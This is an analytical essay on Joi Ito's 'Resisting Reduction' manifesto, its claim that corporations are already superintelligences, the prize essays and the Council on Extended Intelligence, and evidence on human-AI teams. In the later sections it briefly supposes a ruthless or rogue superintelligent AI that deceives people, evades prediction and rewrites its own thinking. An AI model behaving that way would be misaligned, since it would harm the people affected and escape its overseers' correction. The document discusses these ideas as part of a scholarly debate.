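# Joi Ito's "Resisting Reduction" and the claim that corporations are already superintelligences

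## What Ito's manifesto says about growth, the Singularity and corporations

*Resisting Reduction* (2017) is an essay about artificial intelligence, economic growth and complex systems. Joi Ito, a Japanese entrepreneur and investor, wrote it while he was director of the MIT Media Lab, and he called it a manifesto. He criticizes belief in the Singularity, the predicted point at which AI improves so fast that it surpasses and transforms human life. Ito thinks people who look forward to that point make the same mistake as people who run companies for growth alone. Both treat a complex system as if a few measurable quantities could fully describe it, which Ito calls "reduction".

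Ito remarks that corporations are "arguably an amortal super-intelligence". A superintelligence usually means a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and "amortal" means able to die, but not of old age. The remark draws on the corporation analogy, the claim that large firms already are, or at least behave like, superintelligences with goals unlike humanity's. If the analogy holds, people have lived with superintelligence for a long time and have some experience of governing it.

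### The drafts

The literary agent John Brockman prompted the essay. In 2017 he invited Ito to read and discuss *The Human Use of Human Beings*, by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, with a group of thinkers working on a book together. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines, animals and organizations. Ito had long meant to write against the Singularity, and he credits the Wiener discussions with some of the essay's ideas.

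Ito and the MIT Press planned to publish the manifesto in three phases: an open draft on the platform PubPub, where readers could comment; an issue of the *Journal of Design and Science* with a revised version and other people's essays; and a printed book. All three phases happened. The Media Lab announced the issue in *JoDS Issue 3*, an essay competition brought in more writers, and the book, *Against Reduction*, by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2021), included the manifesto as its appendix.

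The Media Lab's record dates the essay to 14 November 2017, and Ito (2018) also wrote "November", though he misnamed the essay "Reducing Reduction". But the website Boing Boing had already quoted the conclusion on 31 October, in *Resisting Reduction Manifesto*. Version 1.0 was out by 20 December, when Boing Boing reported "major advances" on the October draft without saying what they were. The three paragraphs of the conclusion quoted in October are unchanged in 1.0, so the advances must be elsewhere. In version 1.2, Ito (2018) put the second phase in the past tense and left the abstract unchanged. He then reworked the whole argument for *The Practice of Change* (2018), his doctoral dissertation at Keio University in Japan.

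Some readers' comments ended up in the text of *Resisting Reduction*. On the journal's page for the essay, the Harvard biologist Martin Nowak gave a definition of "fitness landscape" that Ito used almost word for word as a footnote. The cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the musician Ryan Tanaka left a joint thread of comments, which somebody then pasted into the copy on Ito's own site as if Ito had written it. The pasted text is the paragraph that begins by calling the essay brilliant and the one after it, and readers of that copy can skip both.

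### Many currencies and one

Ito starts with photosynthesis. Plants turn water, carbon dioxide and sunlight into glucose and oxygen, which other organisms turn into something else. Biologists sometimes call such molecules "currencies", because cells and processes trade them to mutual benefit. Each is useful only for certain processes, and organisms have no way to convert them all into a single currency. When one builds up, a new organism evolves to live on it. Over billions of years, in Ito's telling, this has produced systems that regulate themselves.

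Human civilization, by contrast, runs on money and power. Ito blames a "master currency," a measure into which every other value is converted, for making many corporations and institutions lose their original purpose. He writes that for-profit firms now put exponential financial growth first and so behave like cancers. Healthy cells limit their own growth and even destroy themselves if they stray into the wrong organ, while cancer cells grow wherever they are.

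Biology supports Ito's argument less than he suggests. Cells have something close to a common currency, the molecule ATP, which powers a huge range of processes. Ito also says that reproduction and survival have driven the evolution of species. That is one measure of success, and all the variety he admires evolved under it, so a single measure need not reduce variety. Whether money does so in a particular firm depends on the firm and can't be settled by ecology. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, raised a related doubt in the comments: some evolutionary biologists hold that greed is an adaptation, in which case the paradigm Ito objects to is also a product of nature.

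### Growth as a faith

For what companies are, Ito borrows a phrase. Wiener, he writes, called corporations "machines of flesh and blood" and automation "machines of metal"; Ito adds the Silicon Valley giants as "the machines of bits". Wiener's own sentence is broader. The website The Past Presented, in *The Human Use of Human Beings (Norbert Wiener)*, gives it in full, and there the machines of flesh and blood are "bureaus and vast laboratories and armies and corporations". Wiener warns that neither sort of machine will return right answers to people who ask it the wrong questions. An army has no shareholders. Wiener was worried about handing decisions to any large organization, and Ito turns this into a worry about organizations that chase money. (In the dissertation Ito moved closer to the original and wrote "organizations such as corporations".)

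Ito draws on Wiener to criticize the pursuit of unlimited growth. He quotes Wiener on the difference between believing in progress as a fact and believing in it as an ethical principle, two beliefs that Wiener thought many Americans confused. Ito also borrows Wiener's image of people who kiss the whip that lashes them. For Ito, the whip is the idea that humans exist for the sake of progress and that progress requires unlimited growth.

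Ito calls the Singularity a "new religion" and the natural next step in "the worship of exponential growth". In his account, the belief arose among people who became rich and powerful by using computers to solve problems that everybody had thought too complex for machines. They concluded that computers would go on to master everything else, and hardly anyone was around to contradict them, since their neighbors in Silicon Valley had prospered in the same way. Ito describes this as positive feedback, in which success strengthens the belief, with very little negative feedback to check it.

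This is plausible as a description of a social circle, but the evidence is thin. In version 1.0, Ito quotes no believer and cites no survey of what technology executives think. The dissertation names two believers, the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, but gives no evidence that either came to the idea through a love of growth. Ito also admits that some believers expect a judgment day and don't welcome the Singularity. Worship of growth doesn't seem to explain why these people expect growth to end badly. Even if Ito is right about where the belief came from, it could still be true, because people can arrive at a true forecast for bad reasons.

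### The remark about superintelligence

Believers in the Singularity hope that computers will extend human thought and end death from aging. Ito answers that corporations already have something like this. They last as long as they stay solvent and are more than the sum of their parts, which makes a corporation "arguably an amortal super-intelligence". He reasons that if corporations are the forerunners of what humanity will become, it seems "hopelessly naive" to expect more computing to solve the world's problems.

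Ito's whole case is a few sentences long. He describes no firm that outthought anybody, does not compare a firm with a gifted person or a small team, and proposes no test that a firm could fail. His two grounds also do not establish the conclusion. A monastery outlives its monks and does things no single monk could do, and much the same is true of a coral reef, but nobody considers a reef highly intelligent. Ito needs to hedge with "arguably", because getting from "more than a sum of their parts" to superintelligence would require knowing how well firms think.

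The remark also fits badly with the text around it. If firms are superintelligent and do great harm, then superintelligence is possible and dangerous, as the more pessimistic believers in the Singularity maintain. Ito seems to want firms to serve as a warning about superintelligence, but in the next line he denies that more computation makes anyone more intelligent.

It helps to pull apart three claims that run together in these pages, since each could be true without the others:

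- Firms are superintelligent.
- Firms pursue narrow measures at other people's expense.
- Belief in the Singularity comes from the same paradigm as the worship of growth.

The cancer passage supports only the claim about narrow measures, because a tumor isn't intelligent. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* gives another reason to separate that claim from the one about intelligence. He wrote that machines that in no way surpass human intelligence may still surpass people at particular tasks, and that people may not understand what the machines are doing until the task is over, when criticism is too late to be useful. The same could be true of a firm that acts sooner than its regulator, even if it doesn't think better.

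### Designing from the inside

Ito rejects the Singularity and turns to second-order cybernetics, a later branch of the field, for another way to think about machines. In first-order cybernetics, the scientist observes a system from outside and the engineer adjusts it. For example, someone who installs a thermostat is outside the loop formed by the heater, the sensor and the room. In second-order cybernetics, the observer is part of the system. Drivers who complain about congestion are adding to it, and Ito quotes his colleague Kevin Slavin: "You're Not Stuck In Traffic—You Are Traffic." Ito puts climate change, poverty and chronic disease in this second category. They are partly the results of earlier solutions, such as ever-rising productivity, so he does not expect more resources and tighter control to cure them.

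Ito therefore finds the name "artificial intelligence" misleading, because it suggests a mind separate from everything else. He prefers "extended intelligence", which treats intelligence as a property of the whole system of people and machines. He and Slavin had introduced the term before the manifesto, in a February 2016 essay that Ito reprints in the dissertation. There they call intelligence "a fundamentally distributed phenomenon" and ask whether it has ever resided in one skull. They also side with Douglas Engelbart over John McCarthy in an old disagreement. In 1963 McCarthy started a laboratory at Stanford to build a thinking machine within a decade, while Engelbart set out to build computers that would make small groups of people smarter.

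Their best concrete evidence comes from chess. They write that teams of humans and computers beat both the strongest players and the strongest programs. That evidence is now weak, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. A human and a machine together can think better than either alone in some field for a while, and then lose that advantage.

A corporation with a computer network already meets this definition of extended intelligence, because it connects many minds and machines that each do what they do best. Ito and Slavin see the danger in general terms and ask whether such a collective could "go horribly wrong", like the Borg, the hive mind of *Star Trek*. But the definition doesn't distinguish good collectives from bad ones, so Ito has to distinguish them by what they are for and who shapes them.

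Ito wants systems to be shaped through participant design, which means design by those who are part of the system. His slogan is "Humility over Control". He writes that people should stop trying "to control or design or even understand systems", yet in the same sentence he asks them to design systems that take part responsibly in larger ones. The system's purpose, in his view, should be "the increase of a flourishing function", where flourishing means vigor and health rather than scale or power. One could measure how creatively a system adapts, how resilient it is, and whether it uses resources "in an interesting way". These are more humane measures than profit. But in the rest of the essay Ito tells readers to distrust the goal of increasing a function, and he does not explain what would stop people from gaming this one too.

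### Goals before rules, and songs before laws

Ito draws on Donella Meadows, a system dynamics researcher who had worked at MIT and who ranked the places where a person can intervene in a system. In *Places to Intervene in a System*, reprinted by Nonprofit Quarterly, she recalls growing angry in a meeting at a plan for "growth, growth at any price" with weak controls, and writing nine items on a flip chart. The version in Ito's dissertation has twelve. Numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards are at the bottom. Stocks, delays and feedback loops come above them, followed by information flows and then the rules, in fifth place. The power of a system to reorganize itself is fourth and its goals are third. The paradigm that gives rise to the goals is second, and the power to step outside paradigms is first.

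If the ranking is right, it counts against most corporate regulation, which works on numbers and rules. Ito's example is Monopoly. Elizabeth Magie patented *The Landlord's Game* in 1904 to teach children how rents enrich owners and ruin tenants. Ito says Parker Brothers kept the rules much the same but changed the goal to bankrupting your friends. The example confuses the designer's purpose, which was to teach, with the player's aim, which is to bankrupt the others. A firm also has both a purpose that its founders or the law had in mind and a target that its managers work toward, and somebody can change either without changing the other.

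Ito thinks culture is the layer with the most potential. Music can influence a system without commanding it, he writes, and songs tend to outlast laws. The manifesto offers little evidence for this beyond examples that hearten him, such as the Shinto priests who have rebuilt the shrine at Ise every twenty years for 1,300 years. His dissertation has a stronger example. Health workers in Cambodia failed to cure iron deficiency with supplements and lessons, then heard a local story about a lucky fish and made iron ones for people to put in their cooking pots. People used them, and their health improved. So culture can succeed where information fails, at least when the people who must change also benefit. The shareholders Ito asks to give up growth would not benefit in the same way. He concedes that the hippies tried something similar in the 1960s and 70s and that consumer culture won.

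### The S-curve in 2026

Ito makes two statements about AI progress that later events can test. One is about curves. The start of an S-curve looks a lot like an exponential, he says, and most people outside the Singularity "bubble" expect growth to slow and things to adapt, as even pandemics run their course. In the dissertation he gives the formula:

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When x is far below zero, this is almost exactly e^x, a pure exponential. The curve's proportional growth rate is 1 − S, where S is the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the curve grows 99 percent as fast as an exponential, and at 50 percent it grows half as fast. Ito is therefore right that the early data look alike. His claim that believers expect "all curves go vertical" is weaker, because an exponential has a finite value at every date and never becomes vertical. Only a process whose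 proportional growth rate keeps rising can reach infinity in finite time.

This can be compared with AI progress up to late 2026. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, for tasks that are mostly software. The length was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

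These numbers rule out an S-curve that was already flattening around the abilities of 2017 or 2025, but an S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits any finite run of steady doubling equally well. Ito named neither a ceiling nor a date, so his claim is hard to refute but rather uninformative. The Singularity, as defined here, also does not require unlimited growth, because AI that leveled off far above human ability would still surpass and transform human life.

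The other statement is that more computation makes us only "more computationally powerful", not more intelligent. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question about how waves focus that had been open since 1991, and OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a space a needle can turn in, in every dimension. The year before, human mathematicians had proved it only up to three dimensions. Better algorithms helped as well as bigger computers, so the proof does not isolate the effect of computation. Still, if Ito meant that machines built on ever more computation would not do the work people call intelligent, he was wrong. One can reply, following Wiener, that proving theorems is only performance at a task. But superintelligence is defined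 by performance at tasks, so this reply concedes the point in dispute.

Because the sentence is about "us", it can also mean that a society with theorem-proving machines may be no better at choosing what to want. Neither the doubling times nor the proof is relevant to that claim, which is probably closest to what Ito cared about.

### What Ito wrote afterwards

In his dissertation, submitted in July, Ito (2018) keeps the manifesto's references to the S-curve, cancer and an "amortal super-intelligence". He is a little milder about faith and harder on companies. He changes "worship" of exponential growth to "pursuit", and adds "rather like our contemporary corporate world" to the sentence on cancerous cells. He also adds attention to money and power as a currency, which the Internet converts into the other two. In the dissertation's abstract, he gives markets more credit than he did in the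 manifesto, including for progress against infectious disease, before calling for a move away from growth for its own sake.

Ito followed the manifesto with an article in *Wired*, which the Berkman Klein Center excerpted in April 2019 in *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*. He still calls the Singularity a religion there, but he describes computation as only "seemingly" knowable and controllable, a qualifier missing from the manifesto. According to the website Futurist Gerd, Ito blames most modern problems on the "Singularity dream" of exponential growth. If that wording is his, it is a stronger claim than the one in version 1.0 of the manifesto. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, liked the article but preferred "networks" to "systems", arguing that a system implies a built-in goal and an ecosystem has none. This objection is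 awkward for Ito because he takes his model from ecosystems but his method from a list that ranks goals near the top.

Ito resigned from the Media Lab in September 2019, amid criticism of MIT's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, from whom Ito had raised money. He gave his own account of this in a statement in early 2026, when he was a university president in Japan. The statement does not discuss the Singularity or corporations. Neither does *obsidian-net*, a spring 2026 post on his site under the name of jibot, an AI agent he runs. The post describes a personal wiki of some 4,300 files that the agent expands and cross-links while Ito "remains the editorial authority", and it calls the agent and wiki "one system". This roughly fits Ito's 2016 definition of extended intelligence, applied to one person's notes. Because Ito did not sign the post, it is better evidence of how he works than of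 what he now thinks about the Singularity.

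## The prize essays, the book and the Council on Extended Intelligence

In February, Ito (2018) posted a call for essays on resisting reduction, "broadly defined". Entrants had until 2 March to propose an idea in at most 300 words, and semi-finalists had until 1 June to write 3,000 to 5,000 words. MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future* reports more than 260 entrants, a double-blind review and ten winning essays, the most the rules allowed. The Media Lab and a fund for open-access publishing paid $10,000 for each winning essay.

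In a double-blind review, judges don't know whose work they are reading and authors don't know who is judging. The blinding was probably weak for at least one winner, Nicky Case, who designs games that explain complex issues. Case posted the first third of the essay on a personal site, on a page dated 6 February that linked to the full text at the journal. A judge who had read that page would have recognized the proposal.

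The judges edited the journal that had published Ito's manifesto, so the winning essays are weak evidence of what the wider world thought of it. Some of the essays still disagree with Ito on points that matter to his argument.

### Networks that still have owners

Gary Zhexi Zhang, then a graduate student in art at MIT, wrote "Systems Seduction" about the hope that a decentralized network will have no boss. In the version that Arista and colleagues printed, he takes Ito's manifesto as a sign that cybernetics has returned, and he traces the current obsession with data and simulation to *The Limits to Growth*. That 1972 book used World3, a computer model of the whole planet, to warn that the world system would collapse within a century if business went on as usual. Its lead author was Donella Meadows, and Ito relies on her ranking of places to intervene in a system. So one of the best-known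 attacks on unlimited growth rested on a model that reduced the planet to a set of equations. Ito treats systems thinking as a cure for reduction, but any model of a system leaves out nearly everything, and someone has to choose what to include.

One of Zhang's examples is blockchain, a way for many computers to keep a shared record without a central authority. In a passage quoted in Velcro City's *The aesthetics of decentralisation*, he calls blockchain's story so far "a tale of financial speculation" that has rewarded bankers and venture capitalists. He then separates production from control, arguing that the sharing economy and social media have decentralized production, since huge numbers of people now make the things of value, but centralized corporations keep the wealth. Zhang thinks networks that serve everyone are easy to imagine but would require governance, "by nationalization or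 other means".

A ride-hailing company's drivers, for example, may work in a thousand cities and never meet a manager, while one office sets the fares and takes a share of each. A map of who communicates with whom would make the company look decentralized, but it would not show who gets the money. Ito's model leaves this out too. He describes flows and feedback among many parts, and he takes his example from plants, where glucose has no owner and the question doesn't arise.

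In his master's thesis, *The aesthetics of decentralization*, Zhang (2019) concludes that the decentralized web "falters as a political project" because its builders try to create new kinds of social life through software without changing the structures of capitalist society. He still values it as a metaphor that helps people imagine other arrangements. This is a fair reply to Ito's hope that songs outlast laws, because culture may change what people want from a platform without changing who owns it. Zhang's own remedy is less convincing, at least in its first form, nationalization, which would give the public a claim on the profits but move control from one center to another.

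### Who gets to take part

Ito wanted the people inside a system to design it. Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary transgender scholar who then taught at MIT, begins *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* with the body scanner at Detroit's airport, a system whose participants had no such influence. When a passenger steps into the machine, the operator presses a button for male or female, and the software compares the passenger's body with a statistical norm for that sex. The software would mark Costanza-Chock's chest as an anomaly if the operator chose "male", and the groin if the operator chose "female". Either choice led to a physical search, for which the rules again required a male or a female officer. On the June 2017 trip described in the essay, two officers disagreed in front of the line about which of them would do the search.

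Costanza-Chock agrees with Ito that designers reduce success to efficiency and profit, but thinks Ito is also being reductive if he blames capitalism alone. The airport scanner supports this point, because a government agency runs it to find weapons, and it would sort passengers into two sexes whether or not anyone made money from it.

The essay also proposes auditing algorithms for combinations of race and sex, drawing on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. She described a case in which Black women sued General Motors for discrimination and lost. The court found that the company hired women, though they were white, and that there was too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general. Costanza-Chock argues that most audits of algorithms make the same mistake because they check error rates by race or by sex, one at a time. For example, a program might be used on 100 Black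 women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men, and fail for 20 of the Black women, 20 of the white men and nobody else. Its error rate would be 10 percent for women, men, Black people and white people, so separate audits by race and sex would find nothing wrong. Only an audit of the four groups would find the problem. Errors rarely balance so exactly in practice, but the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found that computer vision trained mostly on pale male faces did best on white men and worst on Black women. She had to build a new set of test images to show this.

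This is more usable than anything in the manifesto, because an auditor can carry it out and a program can fail it. Participation is harder to put into practice. Costanza-Chock ends with the principles of the Design Justice Network, which prioritize a design's effect on a community over the designer's intentions and hold that everyone is an expert on their own experience. Costanza-Chock says these principles "resonate closely" with participant design. They improve on it by drawing attention to who is harmed by errors. But they include no procedure for when affected people want different things, as travelers who fear a search and travelers who fear a bomb may well do.

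### Machines as relatives

The sharpest criticism of Ito comes from *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), by four Indigenous and allied writers and artists. They call extended intelligence "doggedly narrow" because it still puts human flourishing first, and propose a wider "circle of relationships" that includes animals, stones and machines. They cite as evidence Ito's approval of guidelines for designing AI "around human well-being". This is a single phrase about someone else's guidelines, and much of his manifesto is about ecosystems, but he does leave open what people might owe to a machine.

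The essay draws on three traditions and keeps them separate. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaiʻi, writes that people there have long judged right conduct by what Ito calls flourishing. *Pono*, meaning balance or correctness, applies to land and people together and resists reduction to a single number. Archer Pechawis, an artist, explains that the Plains Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate without ranking one above the other. A record player is animate but a record is not, and some toys become animate while a child plays with them. Suzanne Kite starts from the Lakota teaching that stones are ancestors who speak. She argues that because computers are made of mined materials, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines.

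Pechawis's part is the most persuasive because he reports the objections of his own circle. He raised the idea of AI as kin at a dinner party of mostly Native friends, and most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One later wrote that AI was already an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, immediately gave the words he would use for an AI that was a younger sibling or an older sister. He accepted the idea with the proviso that people rightly treat a baby giraffe and a baby grandchild differently. With that proviso, calling a machine a relative rules out treating it as a slave but leaves open whether anyone may switch it off and whose interests win in a conflict. Lewis and colleagues admit they do not know whether such frameworks can become general guidelines.

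Neither this essay nor Costanza-Chock's uses Ito's remark that corporations are already superintelligences. Pechawis comes close to it. He writes that he is worried about "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations" and carrying out strategies based on the values that led to genocide and environmental collapse, not about a rogue machine that destroys humanity. In his account, the intelligence belongs to machines that pursue goals set by corporations. Zhang's corporations don't need to be brilliant either, since they profit by owning the network. Both writers can blame corporations for great harm without claiming that firms think better than people.

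### Human and machine teams

*How To Become A Centaur* (Case, 2018) is the most hopeful of the four essays and the easiest to test. It starts with Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year Kasparov played the first game of "centaur" chess, in which each side is a human with a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted grandmasters, supercomputers and mixed teams, and the mixed teams beat the other two. Case argues that they won because intelligence has many dimensions. Grandmasters were good at long-term strategy and computers at searching through millions of moves, so each made up for the other's weakness.

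Case says that AI may "maybe" catch up on the human dimensions too, but takes comfort from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random chance on all possible problems. The theorem is true but gives little comfort. If someone guesses each digit in a string of three zeros and ones, any rule for guessing gets exactly 12 of the 24 digits right over all eight possible strings. But nobody has to deal with all possible strings equally often. The problems people care about have patterns, and on those one guesser can be better than another every time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that humans will stay better than AI at any useful task.

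Different strengths are also not enough, because a team has to know whose answer to trust. Suppose a machine is right 90 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, and their errors are independent. A team that always picked the right answer when either of them had it would be right 97 percent of the time. If the person instead overruled the machine in a random quarter of cases, the team would be right 85 percent of the time, less often than the machine alone.

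The results of experiments from the early 2020s mostly resemble the second team's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. They gained when the human was the stronger partner and lost when the AI was, so Case was right about some teams.

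Those experiments used older systems, but the problem persisted with chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. The users often left out facts the model needed or did not take up a correct suggestion. A doctor or a model that asked more questions might have done better.

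Workplace results look more favorable to Case, though they address an easier question. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who worked on product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The experiment shows that AI helped people, but it didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show that people improved on what AI would have done by itself.

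The human strengths Case counted on have since shrunk. Public models can now often finish the long software tasks in METR's tests, which require a lot of planning. On tasks like these, whose answers someone can check, the machine alone is increasingly the standard a human-machine team must beat, as it already is in chess. People can still help when they know facts the machine lacks, and they still have to decide what is worth doing.

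Case also claims that teaming up solves the moral problem of making AI share human goals: "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em!" Whether it does depends on which human joins. A centaur made of an advertising manager and a machine will pursue the manager's target, and the people who see the ads are not part of the team. If the manager only approves what the machine proposes, even the manager's values may have little effect.

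### From ten essays to seven

Among the other six winners, Snoweria Zhang retold "Snow White" as a story about an AI mirror, and Vafa Ghazavi wrote about justice in complex systems and the limits of moral mathematics. Jaclyn Sawyer described what social workers could contribute to systems built on data, and Cathryn Klusmeier traced the networks behind diseases that doctors call noncommunicable. Kat Holmes and Molly McCue criticized the myth of the lone pioneer, and Heidi Therese Dangelmaier offered a way to end reductionism "according to girls".

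MIT Press planned to collect all ten in a book in 2019. The German bookseller Schweitzer gives a publication date of 4 February 2020 for a volume edited by Ito, *Resisting Reduction: Designing Our Complex Future with Machines*. It was to have 224 pages and contain the manifesto and nine responses. Dangelmaier is not among the listed contributors.

That volume probably never came out. Booksellers copy such records from data that publishers send before publication, and this one still lists Ito as a director at MIT, a post he had left by then. *Against Reduction*, by Arista and colleagues, came out on 5 October 2021 under a different ISBN, and its publisher's description repeats several phrases from the earlier one almost exactly. The most likely explanation is that MIT Press reworked the first book into the second.

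The reworking was substantial. Case's essay and the one by Holmes and McCue dropped out, leaving seven essays. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, wrote the introduction, and Ito's manifesto moved to an appendix. The description's message also changed. According to the 2020 listing, Ito blames Silicon Valley's "groupthink" and "cult of technology". According to the description of the book by Arista and colleagues, "We need not always resist reduction", because simplifying helps people interpret complicated situations, and the trick is knowing when to simplify. This is a better position than the manifesto's, since nobody can think about a complex system without simplifying it.

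### A council for extended intelligence

While the judges were choosing the essays, Ito's ideas also gained an institution. In June 2018 IEEE and the MIT Media Lab launched the Council on Extended Intelligence with about 50 members. IEEE is the world's largest professional organization for engineers and writes many technical standards, so it was a promising partner for anyone who wanted to turn a philosophy into practice. The Council had three aims:

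- participant design of technology
- data agency, meaning people's control over data about themselves
- measures of prosperity that put people and the planet ahead of growth

The Council on Extended Intelligence drew on the manifesto, but according to its *A Vision for Responsible Participant Design*, the three priorities came from a paper that Konstantinos Karachalios, head of IEEE's standards association, had submitted to a conference in October 2017. The Council promised a product for each priority: teaching materials on extended intelligence, a template for data policy, and a template for a wellbeing indicator that governments could use alongside or instead of GDP.

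*The Case for Extended Intelligence*, a report with a survey for readers, was published by the Council on Extended Intelligence in February 2019. It defines extended intelligence as "the awareness resulting from values-driven participant design" among people, institutions and technology, with human and environmental flourishing as the priority. This changes Ito's idea considerably, because a ruthless company now has no extended intelligence if its priorities are wrong. Unlike Ito and Slavin's definition, the new one separates good collectives from bad ones, but only by stipulating that the bad ones don't count. It also gives no way to detect "awareness", which an engineer would need to decide whether a hospital's software qualifies.

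The members also disagreed on the basics. The report's preferred word for what machines have is "capabilities" rather than "intelligence". In it, the roboticist Edson Prestes says that machines are not intelligent, while Hruy Tsegaye, who founded an AI company, expects that general AI can be. Alex Pentland of the Media Lab suggests thinking of AI and the human organization around it as "a single continuous network". This view is the closest to Ito's remark about corporations, though Pentland says only that AI adds capabilities to an organization.

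The Council on Extended Intelligence has two conflicting aims for data. It wants the law to make data a public resource by default, with access guaranteed to all, but it also wants individuals to control what others collect about them and to have it forgotten. A medical record can't be both open to everyone and controlled by the patient, so someone has to decide which kinds of data fall under which rule. The policy template was presumably meant to do that.

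The most practical part of the report is about public deliberation. Mahmud Farooque of Arizona State University had run exercises in which citizens discussed new technology, but critics pointed out that experts had already framed the questions. So in an exercise on driverless cars, he and his colleagues first had lay people help decide what the issues were. Citizens then discussed those issues, and the organizers passed the results to researchers and officials. The Council planned to support similar pilots on the future of the internet in twelve cities, before larger discussions in 100 countries.

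Others can apply this method, and it answers Costanza-Chock's worry about who sets the terms. But little of it comes from extended intelligence. Farooque's group had already used public deliberation to assess a NASA asteroid mission, and published on it in 2017, before the Council existed. Officials are also free to disregard what the citizens say.

The Council promised a follow-up report by the end of 2019. On its website, it offers the February report for download and says it "will create" both templates. One survey question for policy makers is "How might XI help you in your work?", where XI means extended intelligence. A standards body would normally answer that question before publishing, so its inclusion also suggests that the idea was far from use. Extended intelligence remained mostly a statement of values. The parts that people could apply, such as audits of combined groups and citizens'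 deliberation, came from others and work without it.

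## Whether corporations are superintelligent: aircraft design, strategy games and survival

Others had compared corporations with intelligent machines before Ito. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers published a paper on the comparison in 2012. The inventor Danny Hillis, in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), counted governments and corporations among the "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" that people had long been building.

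The science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang made related arguments in December 2017, weeks after the manifesto. Stross (2017), in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that artificial intelligence had arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844, in the form of the "very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued that technology billionaires imagine a ruthless superintelligent AI because they run ruthless companies.

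Stross and Chiang compare firms with AI mainly in terms of goals, and neither claims that a firm outthinks people. Stross calls firms slow. Chiang complains that they lack insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. He thinks most adults have that ability.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang on Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that firms and future AIs are alike in some ways, such as pushing toward a goal and being able to ignore human values that they "know" about. But he denies that this makes AI any less of a threat. He writes that fusion power plants resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power will never exist. Some of his readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and not about AI. But Chiang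 did make a claim about AI when he wrote that the fear of superintelligent AI reflects the character of technologists and not necessarily a real threat.

Alexander's reply also limits what Ito can conclude from comparing firms with AI. A likeness between them doesn't show that AI is safe or that firms are intelligent. Judging whether firms are intelligent requires looking at what they can do.

### Speed, quality and numbers

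In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks better than any human could, however long the human had to think. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms them.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, applies the categories of speed, quality and collective superintelligence to firms. No number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, so firms don't have speed superintelligence. They don't have quality superintelligence either, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity. Firms come closest to collective superintelligence, because they can design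 every part of a smartphone at the same time or sell coffee in thousands of places.

Bostrom still wouldn't call any present-day firm a superintelligence. He reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than the human groups that exist today, and those groups include firms. This threshold is partly a choice of definition, and someone else could set a lower one. But Bostrom was writing about a change that had not happened yet, and a term that already covered existing firms wouldn't help him describe it.

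### Airliners and Go

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives the most detailed test of the claim in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He goes through the properties that could make an advanced AI hard to handle and asks which of them a corporation fully has.

Whether a corporation is more capable than any individual depends on whether the work can be divided. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have chosen its best player, but the other employees would have added little, and the world champion would still have won.

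Yudkowsky's real example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the Internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the other side's moves. Kasparov won. One game is not much evidence, and a firm would hire the strongest player it could find rather than choose its moves by public vote. It would then play about as well as that player, as in the Go example.

Firms can also plan, work in many fields, understand how people think, and deceive them, because their members can. For the same reason, they are not beyond human prediction. An outsider can usually imagine what a firm might do, unless its researchers have discovered something that nobody else knows.

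Yudkowsky also asks whether firms are "efficient", meaning that no human could spot a predictable error in their beliefs or a better strategy for reaching their goals. He thinks they fail both tests. Very few have even set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time. He suggests this may be because managers dislike having their overconfidence exposed.

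The last two properties are speed and self-improvement. A firm can't think faster than its members or rewrite how they think, while an AI might think faster than people and rewrite its own thinking. Yudkowsky says that when firms try to improve their own decision-making, they tend to end up with more bureaucracy.

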